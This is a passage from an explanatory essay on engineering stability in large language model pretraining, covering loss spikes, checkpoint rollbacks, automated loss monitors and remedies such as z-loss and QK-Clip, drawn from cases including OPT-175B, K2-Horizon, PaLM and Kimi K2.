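Llama 3's engineers are also on that list, but because they changed the data during the run. Their recipe produced few loss spikes, and they never had to intervene to correct a divergence. They raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages in the later stages, and cut back text they had come to consider poor. They also made the final pretrained model by averaging checkpoints from the last phase of training, so its weights need not match those of any single step. The count of three manual interventions reflects how the job kept running, so it is a poor measure of how much people shaped the model.

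### When a lower learning rate no longer helps

In the worked example, the supervisor could nearly always find a learning rate that was low enough. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) eventually could not find one while training Memory³, a model with 2.4 billion weights. They planned two training stages of 4 trillion tokens each. They called the first the warmup stage, although the term usually means a brief rise in the learning rate. In the second stage, the model would learn to use an external store of text.

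The team had tested its learning-rate schedule in short experiments, where it did better than the usual one, but the full run had frequent loss spikes and divergences. After each severe divergence, the team went back to the last checkpoint before it and resumed with a lower learning rate. This worked until about 3.1 trillion tokens, when lowering the rate no longer prevented divergence and the team ended the stage.

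The second stage started from the latest checkpoint of the first and lasted only about 120 billion tokens, or 3% of the plan. Yang and colleagues suggest that this checkpoint, saved just before the breakdown, was already on the brink of divergence. The second stage's lower learning rate delayed the failure only briefly. The latest checkpoint is the obvious one to restart from after a hardware fault, because it loses the least work, but after a divergence it may be the worst one available, because it may already contain the problem.

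Neither stage of Memory³'s training ran to its planned end, but the organisation still reached its target and got a usable model. After fine-tuning, Memory³ averaged 63.3 on the team's set of benchmarks, compared with 51.8 for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

### Automation since then

Llama 3's numbers come from a company that built its own recovery tools. Elsewhere, people continued to handle more of the recovery themselves. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because existing frameworks didn't support automatic recovery. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says the engineers who trained the Salamandra models had to submit a new job manually after every error. It also says the cluster's scheduler can easily queue follow-up jobs in advance.

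After a failure, someone may also need to find out what went wrong, which has been harder to automate than restarting. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 reports of failed language-model training jobs on a large cloud platform from May 2023 to April 2024. The jobs used 941 processors on average. Diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average, and 41.9% of failures took more than a day to diagnose.

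The study's introduction states that 89.9% of cases needed "detailed manual log analysis". However, this figure is the share of failures for which the logs were useful. Engineers diagnosed 53.9% of the failures from training logs alone and 36.0% from logs combined with other monitoring data. Reading the logs was manual work, with an average of 16.92 gigabytes per failure.

This is consistent with Llama 3's 99%. Meta counted every interruption of one job, including the many that a program could fix by swapping a machine. Jiang and colleagues counted reports users filed asking the platform's engineers for help, usually after trying to solve the problem themselves, so their count left out most of the easy cases.

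The diagnostic tool L4 narrows the search. It discards log messages that also appear in successful jobs, then looks for nodes whose logs differ from other nodes' logs and for steps that differ from other steps. In tests, the faulty node was among its top five candidates 80% of the time. Engineers still diagnose the failure, and users still apply the fix.

A system can sometimes recover without diagnosis, as the Aurora job did. Foreman's setup has three layers of such recovery, all of which respond to a job that has stopped. One restarts a stalled process within seconds, another swaps in a spare node within minutes, and the last resubmits the whole job when it crashes or reaches its time limit. A job that needs 512 nodes reserves 522, leaving ten spares.

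Faults that corrupt the arithmetic without stopping the job are harder to catch. ByteDance's ByteRobust system looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradient, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), so it detects a fault only after the fault has affected training. The paper also reports that ByteRobust achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

The update rule may absorb some of these errors on its own. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which draws on 7,664 training runs with hardware faults, describes the common argument that training is noisy anyway, clipping dampens large errors, and one bad update is tiny compared with all the others combined. The paper accepts that this argument has merit for an occasional error but warns that it may not hold for a permanent fault, which recurs step after step. Restarting on the same faulty GPU would not fix a permanent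 fault, and any checkpoint saved after the fault began may contain its effects.

The newest work mainly makes recovery faster. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) deals with failures that interrupt training but leave the hardware usable. Its system keeps a protected copy of the training state on the same machines, outside the training process, so the job doesn't have to reload a checkpoint from storage and redo the lost steps. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, over 95% of the time was productive. This work doesn't address what to do when the loss diverges, and K2-Horizon's logs show that rollbacks were still happening in 2026.

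### The run nobody made

The logs of these runs record what people did and how the loss changed afterward. Nobody ran the same job without the repairs, so the logs cannot show how the loss would have changed otherwise.

When a GPU dies, the job stays stopped until something restarts it, so the restart causes the recovery. The effect of intervening after a divergence is much less clear. Some of OPT-175B's divergences might have subsided without intervention, and a lower learning rate from the start might have prevented them, though perhaps with slower learning. The engineers also made several kinds of change over the same two months, so it is difficult to separate the effect of tighter gradient clipping from that of lower learning rates or newer software. Memory³'s published loss curve is even less help because it omits the divergences that the team rolled back.

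One could test a single repair by resuming twice from the same checkpoint, once with the change and once without. A few thousand steps would probably show whether the change prevents the divergence. To find out whether it also alters the finished model, one would have to train both copies to the end, and each full run of OPT-175B required about a month of uninterrupted training on roughly 1,000 GPUs.

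## Rollbacks in K2-Horizon, a 2026 run with published logs

Nobody can rerun OPT-175B without its repairs, but a complete log would at least show which steps the engineers discarded. Most teams publish only the steps they kept. K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, is an exception. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the models' weights, code and training data on 3 September 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). The training logs are also public, and the team has analysed both the abandoned branches and the steps that led to the finished models.

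The largest model has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion per token. Its pretraining ran for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens, with AdamW and gradient clipping at 1.0. After each warmup, the learning rate stayed at its peak of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ regardless of the loss. OPT-175B's engineers lowered the learning rate when they rolled a run back, so K2-Horizon comes much closer to isolating the effect of reloading.

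*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) treats automatic restarts as routine operation and reserves the word "interventions" for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. This draws a boundary based on what changes, whereas the organisation boundary is based on who acts. If an engineer sends the run back 3,500 steps and changes nothing else, that is not an intervention in the team's sense, even though a person made the decision.

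### How the loss monitor works

The run saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens. When hardware fails, a program relaunches the job from the most recent valid checkpoint, much as in the Aurora job. A separate monitor watches the training loss:

1. Every 30 minutes, it reads the loss at each step of the past 35 minutes. The overlap helps it catch a spike that straddles two readings.
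2. It looks for ten consecutive steps in which every loss is above 0.97 and the largest is above 1.2.
3. If it finds them, it relaunches the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps.
4. It also applies a looser test, for five consecutive steps above 0.95 with at least one above 0.99. Passing this test only sends the engineers a notification.

Near the end of the run's first phase, the loss averaged 0.88. A single step at 1.07 would trigger neither test. If the loss settled at 1.0, the engineers would get a notification, but the monitor would never relaunch the run, because no step would exceed 1.2.

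The monitor can act only after a spike has started, and the team found little that would let it act sooner. The length of the gradient helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the length nearly doubled the odds of one. The team suspects that this rise is already part of the spike.

The monitor also misses problems that don't show up in the training loss. In a later training stage of the 3.7-billion-weight model, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no corresponding loss spike.

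### Spikes on accepted and erased branches

To count spikes, the team uses a measure that adapts to the run's recent behaviour. For the loss y(t) at step t, let m(t) be the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run. Let MAD(t) be the median distance between the losses in that window and their running medians. The score is

z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 × MAD(t))

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians suit this purpose because a few extreme losses barely change them. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

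In one example from phase 1, the loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012 in loss, so an episode would begin at a loss of about 0.95, and the monitor's limit of 1.2 was a z of about 26. Half of the phase 1 episodes lasted four steps or fewer, and the median episode peaked at a z of about 17, so the monitor would have missed the typical episode.

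If a run reaches step 1,000 and then resumes from a checkpoint at step 750, the first version of steps 751 to 1,000 has no influence on the final model. The team calls the discarded steps an erased branch, and calls the chain of segments that led to the final model the accepted trajectory. It scores both against the accepted trajectory's medians.

| Model | Steps | Accepted episodes | Erased episodes | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
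|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

In phase 1 of the 375B model, 69% of spike episodes were on erased branches, compared with 35% in phase 2. These shares overcount separate problems, because each time the run replays the same steps and spikes again, the spike counts as a new episode.

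The 375B model had 40 rollbacks in all, and 35 of them followed a spike. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, which is nearly 1% of the run. The team counts any rewind of more than 250 steps as a rollback, whether a person or the monitor triggered it, so 40 is not a count of human decisions. (Elsewhere the team also uses "rollback" for the monitor's usual return to the latest checkpoint, which is a restart in the terms used here.)

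### The smaller models and K2-V2

The 375B model had 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in phase 1 and 4.6 in phase 2. Four of the five smaller models had at most 1.2. The fifth, the 7B model, had 3.9, and one of its rollbacks discarded 22,124 steps, more than any other rollback in the family. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the rollbacks.

The batches of text don't by themselves determine the number of episodes either. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step, yet the 3.7B model had 225 accepted episodes and the 36B model had 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and they had 403 and 100. A batch that disrupts one model's training evidently may not disrupt another's.

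The 3.7B model went through 225 accepted spike episodes with only one rollback, of 453 steps, so the number of spikes is a poor measure of how much intervention a run needed.

The same institute already had a policy on which spikes to leave alone. *LLM360 K2* calls a spike benign if it has little effect on the model and malignant if it does damage. Spikes usually coincide with large gradients, which clipping scales down, so the weights move little during a brief spike. But a spike can last for more than 100 steps, and some of its gradients are small enough to escape clipping. The team judged these long spikes destructive and rolled the run back to avoid them. The run had two major ones.

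*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes how the team automated this policy for a 70-billion-weight model, released in December 2025. The monitor had the same two-threshold design as K2-Horizon's. If it detected a wide spike at step t and the run saved a checkpoint every I steps, it went back to

t(rollback) = ⌊t / I⌋ × I

which is the last multiple of I at or before t. It left narrow spikes alone. The reason for acting on wide ones was that they "sometimes hurt downstream task performance", so even the team's own experience was that some did no harm.

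In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In K2-Horizon's 32B model, the closest match to K2-V2 in design, the share was 52%. K2-V2's learning rate declined over the run, while the 32B model's stayed at its peak, and the K2 team suspects this is why the 32B model's spikes continued. The 0.9B model, the only one in the new family whose learning rate declined during pretraining, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40%.

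### Stuck near step 199,500

The K2-V2 team expected its formula to guarantee a restart from a "known-good checkpoint", but late in phase 1 of the 375B model's training, the same formula repeatedly gave a bad checkpoint.

Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 12.4, so this model was assigning very low probabilities to the correct tokens. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of the six the loss spiked again between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

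After a rollback to step 196,000, the run repeated the 3,500 steps up to step 199,500 and passed the trouble spot without a spike. Four later resumes from step 199,500 also passed it. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the spike near step 200,520 only after a rollback to step 200,000.

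If most of those forty resumes ended in a spike, this one stretch supplied roughly a fifth of phase 1's 184 erased episodes.

If nobody changed the settings, going back further probably helped because it gave small rounding differences more time to grow. The replays were evidently not exact repeats, since the spike came at slightly different steps and one attempt in six got past that point. Large jobs usually have rounding differences because the order in which processors combine their results can vary. Their effect is small over 40 steps, but over 3,500 steps they can probably carry the weights to a noticeably different state.

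The checkpoint's position was also a matter of luck. The checkpoint at step 200,500 came only about 20 steps before the spike and may already have contained its cause, as Memory³'s last checkpoint probably did. A spike 240 steps after a checkpoint would have left a much wider margin. The formula uses only the step at which the loss rose, which is weak evidence of when the trouble began.

The monitor has no guard against resuming endlessly from the same checkpoint. The team left it out on purpose, so that an engineer would notice repeated failures at one step, look at the checkpoint and decide how far to go back. The Aurora relaunch program, by contrast, gave up after two attempts that completed no steps. K2-Horizon resumed more than forty times, which suggests that engineers took a long time either to notice the failures or to be convinced that the checkpoint was the problem.

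It isn't always clear which part of the setup stopped a failing attempt. In one resume from step 199,500, the loss rose above 9 at step 199,540, and the run stopped at step 199,543. The monitor's published restart test requires ten consecutive high losses, so it cannot have stopped this attempt, but an engineer watching the run may have.

### New data and a discarded optimizer state

The team made its largest change to the run after 210,000 steps, and not in response to spikes. It replaced the data mixture and began phase 2 from the weights alone. The new mixture had larger shares of web text and synthetic examples of reasoning about code, and a smaller share of source code. Training of the 375B model had begun before all the data pipelines were ready, so the team chose the second mixture to make the model's data over both phases match the final mixture for the other models.

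That final mixture came from an outer loop. The team compared three candidate mixtures by training 33 small models of up to 1.5 billion weights on each and extrapolating their losses to production size. It then used results from other test runs to convert these predicted losses into benchmark scores. In separate, longer runs at 1.5 billion weights, the candidate with the most instruction-style data averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and the one with the most web text averaged 36.6. For 31 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the team predicted the reverse order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one.

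The team followed the prediction, although it extrapolated to a model about 20 times the size of the largest in the fit and to 340 times the largest number of tokens. If the team had judged that extrapolation differently, training would have moved towards a different model, even with the same update rule and monitor.

Discarding the optimizer state probably had only a brief effect. AdamW's running average of squared gradients kept 95% of its old value at each step, so less than 1% of the old average would have remained after 100 steps even if the team had kept the state. The running average of the gradients decays faster. The team also raised the learning rate from near zero to its peak over the first 1,000 steps, so it was only a tenth of the peak at step 100, when the new averages had mostly built up.

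The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. It then fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 and 0.98 at the end. The two phases used different text, so the jump is not evidence that the model got worse, but it made the monitor's published thresholds unsuitable. With an average loss of 0.98 or more, most steps would exceed 0.97 even when nothing was wrong, so the requirement for ten high steps would no longer filter out much. A single step above 1.2 could then relaunch the run. The team says that the thresholds must be retuned when the loss range shifts, so the automatic monitor depends on someone noticing the shift.

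Phase 2 had 11 rollbacks, compared with 29 in phase 1. The new data, the fresh optimizer state, or the model being further along in training may have helped. All three changed together, so the counts are not enough to separate their effects.

At the end of pretraining, the team also chose to average the weights of four checkpoints, 1,500 steps apart, and to start the next stage from the average. That stage and the three after it had 30 restarts and only three rollbacks.

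### The log under three boundaries

Under the algorithm boundary, the 154 episodes on the 375B model's accepted trajectory are recoveries, because the loss rose and the update rule brought it down again without a reload. At least one of these spikes had a z of about 950. If the noise was the same as in the earlier example, the loss reached about 12, close to that of random guessing.

The erased episodes are harder to classify. Many loss spikes arise from the run's own weights, data and optimizer state, all of which lie inside the algorithm boundary. In Flint's terms, such a spike is the system's own behaviour rather than a perturbation, and if the loss never came back down, the starting state was outside the basin of attraction.

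If we widen the boundary to the pipeline, the system also includes the monitor's restarts. This system can recover from some spikes that the algorithm alone might not, because each replay takes a slightly different path. It can still get stuck at a checkpoint from which nearly every path leads to a spike. It might eventually have escaped from step 199,500, since one attempt in six got past the worst steps, but at step 200,500 more than forty resumes had not been enough.

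The organisation boundary includes the engineers who went back further. They chose a checkpoint, and a program could make a similar choice, for example by doubling the length of the rewind after every third failure. Adding that rule would move the repair from the organisation to the pipeline without changing the mathematics of training. Replacing the data mixture changes what the model learns, while a rollback sends the run along another path towards the same loss on the same data.

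### A spike that nobody left alone

The encouraging figures for accepted spikes come from a selected group, because the monitor or an engineer discarded any spike that looked bad enough. The remaining spikes were bound to look mild on the whole, and we can infer little from their recovery about what the discarded ones would have done.

In one erased branch, the loss began to spike at step 84,114 of phase 1. It rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When the branch ended at step 84,547, the loss had fallen from its peak but was still above the baseline. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 82,000 and passed the same steps without a spike. The rollback clearly worked, but the abandoned branch was already improving. It might have recovered fully in another thousand steps, or it might have settled permanently at a higher loss.

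Other teams have seen spikes do lasting damage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) compares two runs of MIST, a family of chemistry models. In the first run, the loss spiked and did not recover with continued training. In the other, the team prevented the spikes by changing the network's design and an AdamW setting. The comparison doesn't show whether reloading a checkpoint, with everything else the same, would have let the first run recover.

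*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-weight language model Ling, says that narrow spikes have minimal impact, while wide ones can push benchmark results close to random. When Ling's training software detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the data back into later batches at random, so the run doesn't have to go back. The finding about width agrees with the K2 team's policy of judging spikes by their width. But if only some wide spikes do harm, always rolling them back will discard some work unnecessarily, and there is no way to tell from the log how much.

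The K2 team could have tested this by continuing the branch from step 84,114 for a few thousand steps alongside the main run. The branch passed steps 84,250 and 84,500, where the run would normally have saved checkpoints, and the team could have resumed from either. Outsiders would find this harder now, because the team deletes older checkpoints to save storage and usually keeps only one for every 5,000 steps.

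## Preventing loss spikes instead of restarting after them

K2-Horizon's monitor acted only after the loss had risen, and someone then had to decide how far back to restart training. A training rule that prevents the spike makes that decision unnecessary.

In 2022, engineers dealt with loss spikes by hand. Chowdhery, Narang, Devlin and colleagues reported in *PaLM* (2022) that Google's language model of that name, which has 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes during training. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batches around it.

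The PaLM team replayed the batches that had coincided with loss spikes from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. So a spike depended on the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the weights and optimizer, not on bad text alone. Skipping the batch avoids that combination, but K2-Horizon's replays suggest that changing the run's trajectory in another way might have worked as well.

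The training text still affects whether spikes occur. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, describes many spikes at batches that contained long runs of a repeated phrase. The same run could set off a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or stop doing so after the data was reshuffled. The team removed documents in which a phrase of up to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times, and the training program ignored the loss on any such runs that remained. Spikes became rarer but did not disappear. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to similar text, including sequences of a single repeated token.

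*Every FLOP Counts* reports that Ling's training program skips the update when the loss spikes and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. This automates both PaLM's remedy and OPT-175B's, but the program still acts only after the loss rises.

### What happens when a program skips the batch

Chen and colleagues tested skipping batches on small models, which they made unstable with unusually high learning rates. They began with fast spikes, in which the loss jumps and then recovers. Their program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent level and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed.

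The worst single prediction in one spike came after text ending in "Command", where the next token should have been "ery", to make "Commandery". The model's loss on that token was 610, a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁵. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7. Nothing was wrong with the original English text, so filtering would not have caught it. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well.

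Adding learned factors to the network's normalization layers worked better. These layers rescale the numbers passing through a network to a standard size, and many networks then multiply the result by a learned factor. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same seed and settings, but only one had learned factors. That model trained smoothly in all five pairs, while the other had fast spikes.

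### Rounding error in the output layer

The learned factors did not prevent a slower failure, which Chen and colleagues call a time-bomb spike. The run looks healthy for most of its length, then the loss climbs and never comes back down. They trace this failure to the network's last layer, in five steps:

1. The output layer holds a matrix E with one row per token in the vocabulary. It multiplies E by the network's final activations h to get a score for each token, called a logit: z = Eh. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)).
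2. The gradient for row i is (p(i) − y(i)) h, where y(i) is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Since the p's and the y's both add up to 1, the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged.
3. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, which differs between common and rare tokens. The updates no longer cancel, so the average row drifts, and the average logit drifts with it.
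4. In exact arithmetic, the drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
5. Large runs usually compute the logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers in this format is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, but 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. As the logits drift away from zero, rounding wipes out the differences between them.

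For example, logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. Both then round to −1,024, so the probabilities become 50% and 50%. The damage starts much earlier, since representable numbers near 100 are already half a unit apart.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed only the precision of the output layer. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. They counted a run as a time bomb if its loss was at least 0.01 above its best so far at three consecutive evaluations in the second half of training. The table shows how many runs failed out of five seeds.

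| Output layer | Rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 |
| 32-bit storage, 16-bit arithmetic | not tested | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 16-bit throughout | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those runs failed. This is good evidence that drift causes failures through rounding error. Rounding error also rose by orders of magnitude before each failure.

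Computing the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive, because this layer is one of the largest multiplications in the network. The cheaper remedies limit the drift. One subtracts the average row from every row after each step. Another is z-loss, which PaLM's team introduced. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L(ordinary) + λ (log Z)², where Z = Σ exp(z(j))

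Adding a number c to every logit adds c to log Z, so the z-loss penalty pulls the logits back towards the range where rounding errors are small enough. With the usual λ of 0.0001, a log Z of 10 adds 0.01 to the loss and a log Z of 100 adds 1. PaLM used z-loss and still had about 20 spikes, so z-loss evidently does not prevent every kind of spike.

As a third remedy, Chen and colleagues propose replacing AdamW with gradient descent plus momentum (a running average of past gradients) in the output layer only. This rule never divides by the size of the gradient, so the updates across rows still cancel. OPT-175B's engineers had tried a similar swap for the whole network and gave it up when progress levelled off. Restricting the swap to one layer avoids most of that problem, but when all values were stored in 16 bits, the model still ended at a noticeably higher loss than with the other remedies.

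The remedies also widen the range of learning rates that work. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights and no learned normalization factors at seven rates from 0.1 to 0.3. AdamW failed at the four highest rates and z-loss at the two highest, while the momentum rule worked at all seven. At the lowest rate, z-loss gave a slightly better model. If we count the learning rate as part of the state, as in the worked example, these remedies enlarge the basin of attraction without reloading anything.

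The main doubt is whether the results carry over to large runs. A learning rate of 0.1 is about 700 times the peak rate of K2-Horizon's largest model, although small models tolerate higher rates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models under normal settings.

### Twenty seeds for every setting

Large training runs happen once, so we usually can't tell how likely a failure was. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights on it. They trained each configuration with 20 seeds and counted how many runs diverged.

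A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. This is much stricter than the rules engineers use for rollbacks. The K2-Horizon branch that spiked at step 84,114 would not have counted as diverged, because it ended after 433 steps.

None of the runs on clean text diverged, though with 20 seeds the true failure rate for any one model size could still be as high as about 14%. Noise made divergence more likely, and depth mattered more than width. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise. Noise drawn from a vocabulary of five tokens was the most harmful, and the choice of tokens made little difference. OLMo 2's repeated phrases and Mellum2's repeated tokens also have very little variety, which may be part of why they are disruptive.

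Four of the runs used the same model with 1.3 billion weights and the same 15% noise, and differed only in their seeds. Two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one stayed stable. If an engineer had rolled back the run that recovered, they would probably have credited the rollback with saving it.

The team also found a warning sign inside the network. An attention head is a component that sets how much each token draws on the others. It computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and their attention logit is

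s = q · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns these logits into shares. If one logit far exceeds the rest, nearly the whole share goes to one token, and training can become unstable. With noisy data, divergences occurred only in configurations whose largest attention logit at step 1,000 was above roughly 1,800. When a high learning rate was the cause, the threshold was about 4,000, so the logit can help engineers tell the two causes apart.

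Cleaning the data gave the best models. When the text stayed noisy, normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 seeds had diverged without this normalization.

### Clipping attention logits in Kimi K2

Query-key normalization doesn't fit every network. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a language model with 1.04 trillion weights, describes a design that can't use it because the finished model never fully computes the keys. The team also wanted to use Muon, an update rule that lets a model learn more from the same text than AdamW does. Muon makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in all its directions, and the team suspects that this makes the matrices more likely to grow. Growth has a larger effect in attention because each logit depends on two matrices, so doubling both makes the logit four times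 as large. In a test with 53 billion weights, the largest logit soon passed 1,000.

The team's solution was QK-Clip. After each update, the program takes the largest logit S that each head produced on the current batch. If S is above a threshold τ, the program shrinks the matrices W(q) and W(k) that produce that head's queries and keys:

γ = τ / S, W(q) ← √γ W(q), W(k) ← √γ W(k)

With τ at 100, a head that reaches 400 has a γ of 0.25. Both matrices shrink by half, and the same input would now give a logit of 100. (Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys, so the program leaves the shared part alone and applies the full γ to the matching part of the queries.)

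MuonClip, which combines Muon and QK-Clip, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to the team. The published curve omits the very beginning of training but shows the loss at every later step without smoothing. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold of 100, so no more clipping occurred.

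Like the halving supervisor, QK-Clip monitors a number and acts when it passes a limit. But QK-Clip monitors the logits, which can grow before the loss rises, much as Ashby's critical states come before the fatal limits. K2-Horizon's team found that the size of the gradient gave almost no early warning of loss spikes. The team trained its models without MuonClip, and their loss kept spiking throughout the runs.

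Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so its record doesn't show how many spikes QK-Clip prevented. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on a self-driving system, makes that comparison for a vision model. With a threshold of 1,000, QK-Clip prevented the spikes that appeared without it, and the loss was lower late in training.

Other teams have had to change the rule or have found it inadequate. In preliminary tests for *Motif 3* (2026), several heads shared one key matrix, and repeated clipping shrank it towards zero faster than training could restore it. The engineers protected the shared matrix by dividing the shrinking unequally between queries and keys. They also used a threshold of 100 for main training and 200 for the stage with very long texts.

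*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025), a study of smaller models, found that QK-Clip was unstable at high learning rates. *Musec* (2026) tested MuonClip, also at a high learning rate, and found that it partly limited the growth of the query and key matrices but left the network's other matrices large.

A high logit isn't always a sign of trouble. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally. Further training barely changed that figure. Clipping was unnecessary there, and it did harm when combined with the paper's proposed update rule.

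QK-Clip therefore has good support as a remedy for growing attention logits, but Kimi K2's spike-free loss curve doesn't show that it prevents spikes in general. For instance, it does nothing about drift in the output layer. Other methods can also limit attention logits. In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), normalizing the queries and keys of each head separately kept the logits down under Muon, while normalizing all the heads together had not.

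### Whether the discovery belongs to the system

These methods differ in how much of the setup we have to include before the repair counts as the system's own behaviour.

| Method | What triggers it | What happens | Narrowest boundary that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's rollbacks | a loss spike | engineers go back and skip batches | organisation |
| Ling's skipping | a loss spike | software drops the update and retries the data later | pipeline |
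| QK-Clip | a large attention logit | the update rule shrinks two matrices | algorithm |
| z-loss | nothing; always active | the loss penalizes drifting logits | algorithm |
| Momentum rule in the output layer | nothing; always active | the average row stays put | algorithm |

People found all of these methods, including the ones that now run without human intervention. Moonshot's engineers noticed the growing logits, invented the clip and chose its threshold, which they never had to adjust during the main run.

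One way to decide whether the discovery by Moonshot's engineers is part of the system is to imagine that they left on the day the run started. Kimi K2's program would still have clipped the same heads by the same amounts. If PaLM's engineers had left, nobody would have rolled back the run after its first spike. By this test, Moonshot's engineers explain why the run had its clipping rule, but they did not keep the run stable, just as natural selection explains Flint's tree but does not make it grow.

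The rule's later use supports this answer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library that now includes MuonClip, so a team with no contact with Moonshot can train with it. If discovering a rule made someone part of the system, that team's run would include Moonshot's engineers and everyone who contributed to AdamW or the softmax.

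The boundary of the optimizing system widens if we consider the whole development of a model instead of one run, as it does for the short test runs that settle a learning rate. The system is then the laboratory, including the engineers who fixed Motif 3's clipping rule during preliminary tests, because their work helps keep training on course. Its target is a method that trains models reliably, rather than low loss in any one run.

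The choice of period also affects which failures the system can withstand. A finished rule handles the failure it was built for and may handle related ones. When a failure is new, as the collapsing key matrix was for Motif 3, people have to repair it. Some kinds of repair that people used to make are now automatic. OPT-175B's engineers changed the network's design by hand between attempts, whereas a guard program in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) switches on query-key normalization mid-run when a reading passes its limit. In one test it did so at step 700 and left the normalization on for the rest of training.

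These rules seem to affect where training ends up much less than the data does. Moonshot trained two small models, one with clipping at a strict threshold of 30 and one without, and found almost no difference in their loss and no significant drop in performance on other tests. The z-loss penalty changes the training objective, but mostly by favouring some weights over others that would make nearly the same predictions.

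## OpenAI Five and its rerun without mid-course changes

Removing the engineers from a training run once it starts is usually only a thought experiment, but OpenAI came close to trying it in 2019. Its engineers had spent ten months training one model, OpenAI Five, while repeatedly changing its network, settings and task. They then trained a second model from scratch, using the final version of their code.

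The first model, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, on 13 April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

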